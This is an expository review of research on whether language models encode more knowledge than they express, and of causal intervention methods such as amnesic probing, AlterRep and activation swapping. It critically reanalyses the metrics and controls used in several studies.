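Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define knowledge in a way that applies to both sides. They collect plausible answers to a question, score each one, and count how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

Random scores would give a K of about 0.5. Rewordings of the right answer count as separate right answers, because a model that knows a fact should recognise it in different words. Here is an invented example for the capital of Australia:

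| Candidate | Correct? | External score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | yes | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The city of Canberra | yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Sydney | no | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Melbourne | no | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Perth | no | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two right and three wrong answers make six right-wrong pairs. The external score ranks "Canberra" above Melbourne and Perth, and "The city of Canberra" above none of the wrong answers, so K is 2/6, or 0.33. The internal score ranks "Canberra" above all three wrong answers and "The city of Canberra" above two, so K is 5/6, or 0.83. The relative gap is (5 − 2)/2 = 150%. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise, so it is 0 for both scores.

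An external score uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. The team tested three: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model calls a proposed answer correct when asked to check it. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's hidden state after it had read the question and a candidate answer. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

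average K (internal) > highest average K (any external score) + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that allows for chance variation.

If a probe's right and wrong examples come from different questions, it may learn to detect only whether a question is familiar to the model, rather than whether an answer is right. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained their probe mostly on questions that the model could answer, and paired each right answer with a wrong one that the model had produced for the same question.

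### Answers that never appear

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected a model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples, and added the reference answer to this set if the model hadn't produced it.

The internal score gave a higher K than every external score for each model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40% and ranged from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. An increase in K from 0.50 to 0.70, for instance, is a relative gap of 40%, so a gap of that size doesn't mean that models hide 40% of their facts.

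In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of the questions, the model never generated the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The share was still 7.2% when the team counted only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%. Luck can't explain many of these cases, because the probe had to rank the right answer above many wrong ones. The team's counts for spouse questions imply roughly 200 distinct answers per question.

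A more serious concern is that the added right answers came from Wikidata, while the wrong ones came from the model and may include garbled or invented names. A probe that scored real names higher would often rank the right answer first without any information about who married whom. Adding wrong answers from Wikidata, such as other people's spouses, would test for this.

One of the team's examples shows that K can be perfect even when the probe gives correct answers low scores and barely ranks them above wrong ones. Asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. K was 3/8 by the probability of producing each answer, 5/8 by P(True) and 8/8 by the probe. But the probe gave the best answer, "Volvo Buses", only 0.465, and it scored "Volvo" at 0.080, just above "BMW Group" at 0.065.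 The name "Volvo" also appears in the question.

Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples helped only a little, raising average accuracy from 21.2% for greedy answers to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the reference answer was always among the candidates, but an ordinary user doesn't have that answer. Gemma had the largest gap between internal and external K, yet it gained only one point when the probe chose among Gemma's own samples.

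### Looking further down the list

In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) look for unexpressed knowledge among the tokens that a model ranks highly but does not output. They measure Hits@k, the share of questions for which at least one of the k most likely tokens matches the right answer. For Llama 3 8B on facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, Hits@k rose from 17.2% for the top token to 57.9% for the top five.

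This standard is much easier to meet than a high K. A token counts as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the answer, so "Can" counts for Canberra even if the model is about to write "Canada". A model can also list the right city among five plausible ones without ranking it above the others, whereas K falls whenever a wrong answer ranks above the right one.

Tao and colleagues also tested whether letting models answer "unsure" suppresses correct answers. When they blocked that response, Llama 3 70B's accuracy on facts about the most popular DBpedia entities rose from 11.2% to 23.0%, so it had answered "unsure" to some questions it could get right. The 8-billion-parameter version improved only from 9.8% to 13.6%, although its Hits@100 on the same facts was 90.5%. For most of those hits, the model didn't give the correct answer even when "unsure" was blocked.

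### A model that always says yes

Some knowledge that seems hidden is much easier to reach. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, premises and a conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the others differed from a valid one by a single edit, such as an added "not". The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%.

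A linear probe on the hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, even for argument structures that were not in its training data. The team then looked at the logit margin, which needs no probe:

margin = model's score for YES − model's score for NO.

The model answers YES if the margin is above zero. Its margins were usually higher for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.887, but all its margins were positive, so it answered YES every time. On average they were 4.6 standard deviations above zero. The table shows how this happens, using four invented margins.

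| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with a threshold of 0 | Answer with a threshold of 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| valid | 3.3 | YES | YES |
| invalid | 2.6 | YES | NO |
| invalid | 1.9 | YES | NO |

Villuri and colleagues fitted the threshold on 29 of the 30 argument structures and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each structure. The fitted threshold was about 2.93 and raised accuracy from 50% to 81.0%. Using the median margin as the threshold worked just as well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

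Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect. Accuracy rose to 81.4%, and the average margin moved to almost exactly zero, while the margins stayed in roughly the same order. The examples therefore seem to have helped mainly by correcting the model's bias towards YES. Written reasoning raised accuracy to 90.2%, more than any single threshold could achieve, so it probably also added useful computation.

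The right threshold depends on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. A threshold fitted to one wording worked less well on others, so testers have to re-estimate it for each prompt.

In larger models, the probe improved little on the margin. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, the probe's AUC was 0.989 and the margin's was 0.980. That model still scored only 84.8% when it answered freely, largely because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. A tester who counted these as wrong would mistake a formatting problem for a reasoning error.

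### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may reveal nothing about what is true:

| Case | Margin separates true from false? | Probe separates them? | What could help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | yes | yes | moving the threshold |
| Concealed | no | yes | using the hidden states |
| Absent | no | no | neither |

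The small model's failure on the logic task was mostly miscalibration. The 0.076 difference between the two AUCs suggests that a little of the information was also concealed.

In another task, Qwen3-0.6B had to judge where an ant would be after a series of moves on a grid, and it again answered YES every time. For paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for the margin and 0.581 for the probe. This is close to the absent case, though "absent" means only that a linear probe found little. For two or three moves, the AUCs were 0.587 and 0.704, so the hidden states contained some information that the margin lacked.

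The three cases also leave out a failure the team found with arbitrary answer labels. When "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't, the margin's AUC for the 4-billion-parameter model fell to 0.03 with one order of the options, which is almost perfect separation in the wrong direction. The model had apparently mixed up the two letters, and changing the threshold can't fix that.

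### What the text already gives away

A probe can succeed by using clues in the text instead of the model's knowledge. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic task, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Many of the invalid conclusions must have seemed implausible on their own. The evidence is better for conclusions where the edit swapped the roles of two things in a sentence without changing its words. For these, the AUC was only 0.592 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the model had compared the conclusions with the premises.

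Text clues were an even bigger problem when models wrote their own conclusions. One baseline used only ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model under strict grading, it predicted whether an answer was right with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognise from the text alone.

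The method of labeling answers as correct can also make a probe look better than it is. When the team graded answers by keyword overlap with the reference answer, probes did considerably better relative to the text baseline than under careful grading. Keyword overlap partly measures the form of an answer, and hidden states contain plenty of information about form. A probe for correctness is therefore convincing only if it beats both the margin and a baseline that reads the answer, using labels that don't depend on wording.

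### Recall and truth

Probes may also detect that a model is recalling something, whether or not what it recalls is true. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. A model that wrongly says Barack Obama was born in Chicago is drawing on a strong association between Obama and the city, whereas one that wrongly says an obscure person was born in Portland may have no information about that person.

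The team gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 prompts based on Wikidata facts and collected 8,787 wrong answers. For each error, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its probabilities changed. They called the 1,406 errors with a larger change than the average for right answers "associated", and the other 7,381 "unassociated". The table shows the AUC of several signals for separating each kind of error from right answers.

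| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the subject's hidden states | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Probe on attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probe on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The page views come from outside the model and contain no information about whether a particular answer is right, yet they did nearly as well as the probes on unassociated errors. An AUC of about 0.9 can therefore come mostly from distinguishing familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones. This may also help explain why Orgad and colleagues found that error detectors trained on one data set failed to generalise to others.

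The overlap between right answers and associated errors also limited attempts to train the model to refuse. After fine-tuning on unassociated errors, Llama refused 82% of new cases of that kind, but also 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. After fine-tuning on associated errors, it refused only 33% of new ones. Associated errors made up about 29% of errors on the most popular subjects, where people might expect a model to be reliable, and 1% on the least popular.

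Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect recall, not truth. Part of this result follows from their sorting rule, which counted an error as associated if it depended on the subject as strongly as typical right answers do. But the other hidden states, which the rule doesn't determine, also overlapped heavily. The best probe's AUC of 0.69 is still clearly above chance, so the hidden states contain at least some information that separates true answers from false ones.

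The finding is a smaller problem for K than for probes that compare answers to different questions. K compares candidate answers to the same question, so the subject's familiarity can't favour one over another.

### Multiple-choice questions

The right answer to a multiple-choice question is already in the prompt, so the model only has to choose it. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one linear probe to predict the right option and another to predict the option the model would choose. The "knowledge-prediction gap" is their term for the difference between the first probe's choices and the model's. The table shows how much more accurate the first probe was than the model.

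| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Probe's gain | Qwen 2.5 7B | Probe's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.0% | +0.2 | 90.9% | 0.0 |
| MMLU STEM (science and maths) | 54.7% | +0.2 | 65.2% | +0.2 |
| GSM8K (maths problems) | 32.6% | +4.1 | 47.8% | +2.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56.7% | +19.6 | 58.8% | +21.3 |
| BBQ-Age (stereotypes about age) | 59.9% | +29.3 | 83.2% | +9.3 |

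The gap nearly disappears on the science tests, where hidden factual knowledge should be easiest to find. It is largest on TruthfulQA and BBQ, where a good score also depends on a certain way of answering. In about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer is undetermined. Llama chose this option in 13–27% of cases, and the probe chose it in 38–51%.

Park and colleagues suggest that models override what they encode because they are biased toward definite answers. But a probe trained on labelled BBQ questions could just learn that "undetermined" is often right. Probes trained on one test usually helped little on others, which fits this second explanation, although some helped more on similar tests.

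The researchers also shifted the models' hidden states so that the scores for the model's choice matched those of the knowledge probe. Llama's accuracy rose to 73.5% on TruthfulQA and 76.8% on BBQ-Age. These substantial gains don't establish where the knowledge came from, because the correction also passes on anything the probe learned from the labels. When Qwen had to answer without options, the same method raised its TruthfulQA score only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

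### The clinical hazard study

Comparisons of encoded and expressed knowledge can also mislead when the two are measured on different scales. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B. Physicians had judged that 144 of them described a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. A probe on the model's hidden states separated hazards from harmless cases with an AUC of 98.2%, but the model's responses flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45.1%. The team subtracted one figure from the other and reported a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action.

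The subtraction isn't valid because the two figures measure different things. AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, without any threshold. The 45.1% is sensitivity, the share of hazards that the model flags at whatever threshold its responses apply. Sensitivity would be 100% for a model that flagged every case, even if it knew nothing about medicine, and zero for one that ranked every case perfectly but never flagged any.

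Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The model flagged 65 hazards and correctly passed 216 of the 256 harmless cases, so it was right in 281 of 400 cases, or 70%. The probe was right in 96%, which is 26 points higher. Some of this gap may come from the threshold, which the probe could learn from labelled cases and the model could not.

Two other problems make even this figure doubtful:

- **Scoring the responses.** A program counted a hazard as detected if the response contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". It missed equivalent advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which is natural wording because the prompt said that a care coordinator had passed on the message. A refined program raised sensitivity to 72.9%, so about 40 of the 79 missed hazards were not really missed.
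- **Where the cases came from.** A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A rule that flagged everything written by the physician would be right in 80% of cases without any medical knowledge. The probe may have used such differences in style, since its AUC was already 96% at the earliest layer. Training and testing it only on the physician's cases would help to rule this out.

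Basu and colleagues also tried to use this internal information to improve the models' responses. They adjusted medical concepts inside Steerling-8B, which is built to pass its computations through 33,732 named concepts. In Qwen, they changed features found with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks hidden states into many simpler components. They also pushed Qwen's hidden states towards the average for hazards it had detected. The table shows results for the original scoring program.

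| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts in Steerling-8B | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts in Steerling-8B | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features in Qwen | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Push at layer 22 of Qwen, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Push at layer 23 of Qwen, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones. The sparse autoencoder had no effect, which the team attributes to later layers compensating for the change, though the change may also have been too weak. The strongest push did best, but the team didn't have time to test a random push at the same strength.

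The results are good evidence that these corrections were unreliable. They are weaker evidence that the model knew about the hazards and failed to act, because around half of the "missed" hazards in Qwen were errors by the scoring program. The reported counts also cover only hazards, so a strong push may have corrected some responses by making the model warn of hazards more often in general.

### Definitions and evidence

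Whether the small model that always says YES has hidden knowledge depends largely on how hidden knowledge is defined. Gekhman and colleagues treat token probabilities as external, so by their standard the model expresses most of what it knows through its margin, although a user who sees only the word YES learns none of it. Calderon and colleagues' tests apply yet another standard, since they use only written answers.

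The boundary between internal and external also depends on how many output scores a tester reads. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether an object such as a blue sphere was in a picture. The scores for "yes" and "no" mainly contained information about features that affected the answer, such as blur. With more of the top scores, a probe could also recover the sphere's size and material, which the question hadn't mentioned.

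The formal definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to be higher than every possible external score, but Gekhman and colleagues compared a trained probe with only three fixed formulas for the external score. A probe trained on the output scores might recover some of the knowledge they count as hidden, which would narrow the 40% gap.

Researchers disagree about the evidence for the size of the gap on factual questions. K and AUC both measure how often pairs are in the right order, so they can be roughly compared. In the logic task, the probe improved on the margin by about 1% for an 8-billion-parameter model, while the relative gap for facts averaged 40% in models of similar size. A badly placed threshold can't explain the larger figure, because adding the same amount to every candidate's score doesn't change their order. Villuri and colleagues claim that most of the "hidden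 knowledge" in earlier work is already in the output scores. That claim is therefore well supported for their logic task but not for facts. Testing it on facts would require a probe trained on the output scores and a baseline that reads only the candidate answers.

Wording adds further uncertainty. The definition of K averages over paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used only one wording per question. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues found in *Do We Know What LLMs Don’t Know?* that small changes to a prompt that don't affect its meaning can considerably change which knowledge gaps a method detects.

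We also don't know how far the gap persists in the strongest models. On TruthfulQA, Park and colleagues' probe agreed with the model's choice 60% of the time for Qwen3 4B and 76% for Qwen3 14B, and the probes' advantage in the logic task also shrank as models got larger. But these are small models, and outsiders can't read the hidden states of most leading commercial ones.

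## Changing internal states to test what is used

A probe can find information that a model does not need for its task, such as the irrelevant letter in Ravichander and colleagues' experiment. To test whether the model uses a piece of information, researchers change it inside the model, let the remaining layers run, and see whether the answer changes. Changing only one property is difficult because a hidden state holds everything the model has computed about a token so far, and an edit aimed at one property can easily damage others.

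### Deleting a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words by deleting one property at a time from its hidden states and checking whether its predictions changed.

Their deletion method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), starts from an ordinary linear probe. Suppose the probe tells nouns from verbs by the sign of w · h, where h is the hidden state, w is the probe's list of weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The projection removes the part of h that lies along w:

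h′ = h − (w · h / w · w) w.

Here is an invented example in which hidden states have only two numbers and w = (0.6, 0.8):

| Word | Hidden state | Probe's score | State after projection | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| Verb | (1, −2) | −1 | (1.6, −1.2) | 0 |

Every state now scores zero, so this probe can't separate nouns from verbs. The states with a score of zero make up the probe's nullspace, which gives the method its name. But the two edited states still differ, and a new probe might separate them. INLP therefore trains another probe on the edited states, projects again, and repeats this until a new probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. In this example, a second projection would turn both states into (0, 0), deleting all other information along with the part of speech. BERT's states have 768 numbers, so a projection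 leaves more of the state intact, but each round removes one direction for every label.

Elazar and colleagues used two controls to check that a drop in performance came from the deleted property:

- **Random directions.** They deleted the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this does as much damage, the experiment provides no evidence that the model uses the property.
- **Restoration.** They attached the correct labels to the edited states as extra numbers and retrained the output layer. If performance recovers, the missing labels are enough to explain the damage.

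The clinical hazard study shows why the random control matters, since changing its hazard concepts did no better than changing random ones.

### What BERT lost

In the main experiment, BERT's input was the whole sentence, including the word it had to predict. The researchers edited its final layer. Without the edit, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly. The "dependency label" in the table is a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object.

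| Deleted property | Probe accuracy before deletion | Directions deleted | Words right after deletion | After random deletion | After restoring labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% | 97.3% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% | 96.1% |
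| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% | 96.9% |

The result for the 12 broad parts of speech is the most convincing. Deleting them lowered the score by 32 points, while random deletion lowered it by fewer than five, and restoring the labels reversed the loss. The restored scores are above the original 94% because retraining with the labels also improves an unedited model by three or four points. The restored scores should therefore be compared with 97–98%, and those for the 45 finer labels fall slightly short.

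A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but deleting this information did not lower BERT's accuracy. A property can therefore be easy to read from a layer even when the model doesn't use it there, though it may still matter in earlier layers. In a version of the test where BERT had to fill in masked words, deleting phrase boundaries from some middle layers did lower its accuracy.

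Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of deletion was 0.085, but six properties are too few to rule out a relationship.

It is hard to tell from these results how much BERT uses dependency labels. Deleting the label information with INLP reduced accuracy from 94% to 7%, but random deletion also reduced it to 12%. INLP had removed up to 738 of 768 directions, so very little of the state was left in either case. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to only 74%, which means the edit had also destroyed other information. In the masked version, both deletions left accuracy at 4.7%.

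In the masked version, when the researchers deleted information about the broad parts of speech, BERT's accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, it replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". This pattern makes sense if BERT uses the part of speech, because knowing that a missing word is a conjunction leaves only a few candidates, while knowing that it is a noun leaves thousands. General damage wouldn't explain the drop on conjunctions, since random deletion left accuracy on them at 73%.

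### Deleting less

In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment for three of the properties. They also tried mean projection, which deletes one direction per label. For nouns, the direction runs from the average of all other states to the average noun state. The table gives BERT's accuracy after each kind of deletion.

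| Property | INLP: directions | INLP | Random | Mean projection: directions | Mean projection | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 labels | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 labels | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With INLP, random deletion now did more harm than targeted deletion for two of the three properties, so even the earlier result for the 45 parts of speech did not hold. With mean projection, targeted deletion did more harm than random deletion for all three, and restoring the labels brought accuracy back to about 97%. BERT seems to use dependency labels, but deleting them lowers accuracy by about 15 points instead of 87.

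The size of the effect still depends on the method. LEACE, a related technique that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, lowered accuracy only to 86.8% for dependency labels. A new probe scored 14.3% after either method, so LEACE's weaker effect isn't due to it leaving more of the labels readable to that probe. The comparison is stronger evidence that BERT uses the labels than it is for any estimate of how much.

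The random control is easier to pass when few directions are deleted, because 41 random directions out of 768 will mostly miss anything important. A stricter control would delete directions fitted to meaningless labels.

### When a probe points in the wrong direction

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) object that a probe for one property may also use a second property that tends to occur with it. They prove this can happen even if the right feature alone would give the probe perfect accuracy, because using both features can separate the classes by a wider margin.

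Their example is a classifier that predicts people's professions without using their gender. Suppose that the first number in a hidden state represents profession and the second represents gender, and the classifier checks only whether the first is positive. An ideal gender probe would use only the second number. If gender and profession are correlated in the training data, the probe may instead learn the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction has these effects on two people with the same profession:

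| Person | State before | State after | Profession according to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | changed |
| B | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | unchanged |

The classifier is now wrong about person A. A researcher using amnesic probing would see accuracy fall after "deleting gender" and conclude that the classifier had used gender, but the edit had actually damaged the profession feature. Removing random directions would usually damage that feature less, so the random control wouldn't reveal the mistake. The restoration control is more likely to reveal it, because a person's gender doesn't determine their profession. If the two are strongly correlated, though, restoring the gender labels would recover some of the lost accuracy.

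Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that could not have learned to use the property. One classifier judged whether two sentences contradicted each other. Its training data kept the presence of negation words such as "never" constant, so deleting negation with INLP should have made no difference. But whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for the probe, enough rounds of INLP reduced the classifier to guessing.

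Stopping early doesn't solve the problem. In one artificial task, the classifier had already become more sensitive to the property that INLP was supposed to remove by the time its accuracy began to drop. The projection had mixed the two features, as it does for person A.

### Replacing a value

Almost any damage can make a model's predictions worse, so a deletion experiment depends heavily on its controls. Replacing one value with another is a more specific test because the researcher can predict which new answer the model should give.

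*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of this kind called AlterRep. One sentence in the paper is "The skater the officers love ___ happy", where the missing verb should be "is". If BERT wrongly treated the verb as part of the relative clause "the officers love", it should give a higher probability to "are", which agrees with "officers", than to "is".

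AlterRep uses the directions found by INLP. It splits the hidden state into the part outside those directions, h_N, and a part along each direction w. It then puts all the latter parts on the side that means "inside the clause" or "outside the clause":

h_new = h_N ± α Σ |w · h| w.

Each w has length 1, the plus sign means "inside", the minus sign means "outside", and α sets the strength of the edit. With a single direction and α = 1, a state on the wrong side moves to its mirror image. The noun in the earlier example would move from (2, 1) to (−0.4, −2.2), and its score would change from 2 to −2.

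Ravfogel and colleagues could read the boundaries of relative clauses from every layer of the BERT models they tested, but changing this information shifted the models' choice of verb form as English grammar predicts only in the middle layers. They trained the probes on sentences with only past-tense verbs so that the directions they learned would not contain information about singular and plural verb forms. In BERT-base, directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected sentences with other types, which suggests that the model has a fairly general representation of relative clauses.

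A second family of methods can use probes that aren't linear. The researcher calculates how the probe's error would change if each number in the hidden state changed slightly, then nudges all the numbers towards the desired label:

h_new = h − ε · sign(gradient of the probe's error for the desired label).

The gradient is the list of those rates of change, and ε limits how far each number can move. Some versions repeat the step many times.

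*What if This Modified That?* (2021) used probes of sentence structure to edit the internal states of BERT-style models towards one of two readings of an ambiguous sentence. Edits based on a probe that estimated how far apart words are in the grammatical tree moved predictions for a masked word in the expected direction, but those based on a probe for each word's depth in the tree had no consistent effect. So if an edit fails to change an answer, the researcher may have chosen the wrong probe.

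### Scoring the edit itself

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how well these methods change what they are meant to change. They gave BERT sentences such as "The boy with the keys ___ the door", where the verb should be "locks". The edits targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and were supposed to leave the number of the nearby noun, "keys", unchanged.

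The researchers checked each edit with separate validation probes. To keep these probes from confusing the two nouns, they trained them on data in which the nouns' numbers were independent. If p is the probability that a validation probe gives to the target's new value, then for a property with two values

completeness of a replacement = p,

completeness of a deletion = 1 − 2 |p − 0.5|.

A perfect replacement makes the probe certain of the new value, and a perfect deletion leaves it undecided between the two. For a deletion, p can be the probability of either value. Intervention selectivity measures how little the edit affects the other property:

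intervention selectivity = 1 − change in the probe's prediction / largest possible change.

Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity).

The harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing would have perfect selectivity but very little completeness, so its reliability would be close to zero. The table gives average scores for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength.

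| Method | Type | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | replacement, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | replacement, by gradient | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | replacement, by gradient | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | replacement, by gradient | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | deletion, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | deletion, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

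Replacement was more reliable than deletion in nearly every layer, but no method did well throughout the network. The gradient methods were the most reliable in the first nine layers and AlterRep in the last three, possibly because BERT represents the subject's number less linearly in its early layers.

More reliable edits tended to have a larger effect on BERT's answers. Before editing, BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, and AlterRep reduced this almost to zero at most of the edit strengths tested. This is strong evidence that the edited information determines the verb. But in the final layer, the state of the masked word feeds directly into the scores for "lock" and "locks". A probe for the subject's number in that layer may only be detecting BERT's choice of verb, so edits to earlier layers are better evidence that BERT works out the verb from the subject.

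Canby and colleagues also present their results as a reply to Kumar and colleagues, whose evidence came from linear deletion and from training a model against a probe. They argue that the most serious problems mostly affect deletion and shouldn't count against replacement. Their scores support this for completeness, which replacement improves, but not for selectivity. Kumar and colleagues' main complaint is that edits damage other features, which is a matter of selectivity, and both deletion methods were more selective than any of the replacement methods. AlterRep uses the same directions as INLP, so a slanted probe would distort the edits made by both.

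Even the difference in completeness may be partly due to the test. INLP's score of 0.33 means that the validation probe still gave one of the two values a probability of about 83% on average. Some information about the subject's number may have survived, or the probe may have been unreliable on states unlike those it was trained on. Canby and colleagues favour the second explanation. Turning "boy" into "boys" gives a natural example of a changed number, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so there is no natural example of a perfect deletion. The experiment covered one grammatical task in BERT, so we don't yet know whether the ranking holds for current models.

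### Swapping states between paired inputs

Researchers can avoid probes by running a model on two similar prompts and copying hidden states from one run into the other. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) pairs "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with the same prompt about Bill Gates. If copying the states for "Bill Gates" into the Merkel prompt changes the answer from "German" to "English", the answer depends on something in those states. The names must have the same number of tokens so that the states line up.

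They used 2,000 prompts that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B each answered correctly. First they froze the person's hidden state at a given layer, so that all later layers received the same copy, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still gave the right answer. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. When they put the other person's states into the layers after that point, the models stopped giving the right answer in more than 99% of cases.

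Unlike a probe-based edit, swapping the whole state doesn't require the researcher to know how the model represents information. But the swap copies everything at once, including the person's name, nationality and profession, so it can show where the answer depends on a state without showing which information in that state matters.

### Separating the request from the fact

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Answers*, tried to make that distinction with questions such as "Which continent is Kenya located in?" To answer, a model needs a signal that says which fact to retrieve, and then the fact itself. They studied the hidden state of the prompt's last token in Qwen2.5 3B, in four steps:

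1. **Find the fact.** They averaged the states for two countries each from Africa, Asia and Europe. The differences between the three averages define a two-dimensional space that represents the continent.
2. **Find the request.** They subtracted the state for a question about China from the state for the same question about Kenya, then removed the part in the continent space. They also removed a direction linked to choosing between two items in a prompt. The remainder, scaled to length 1, is the request direction r.
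3. **Edit the state.** They measured how far the state h lies from the midpoint m between the two countries' states, a = r · (h − m). Subtracting a r deletes the request signal, and subtracting 2a r reverses it, so that it points to the other country.
4. **Compare with chance.** They made eight random changes of the same size and counted only the damage beyond the most harmful of these.

They built each direction from one wording of the question and tested it on two others, using 24 new pairs of countries and 96 questions. The table shows how the request and the fact develop over the model's 36 layers.

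| Layer | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| 1 onwards | The request direction shows which of the two countries the question is about, for every question |
| 21 | The request signal begins to grow relative to the rest of the state |
| 27–36 | Deleting the continent information harms the answer |
| 28–36 | Deleting or reversing the request signal harms the answer |
| 33 | The continent information favours the right continent for every question |

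As expected, the request is readable at the first layer, since the two questions name different countries and the direction comes from those same countries. The more interesting result is that changing this signal has no detectable effect on the answer until more than 25 layers later.

At layer 32, where the effect was largest, deleting the request signal changed none of the 96 answers, reversing it changed 15, and swapping the whole state changed all 96. Deletion still reduced the model's preference for the right continent clearly more than random changes did, but a tester who looked only at the final answers would have missed this.

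Reversing the signal at layer 32 also moved the continent information at layer 36 towards the other country's continent. The estimated effect of deleting the signal was too uncertain to show whether deletion changed this information. The signal can therefore change which fact the model forms, but the experiment doesn't establish that the model needs the signal to form it.

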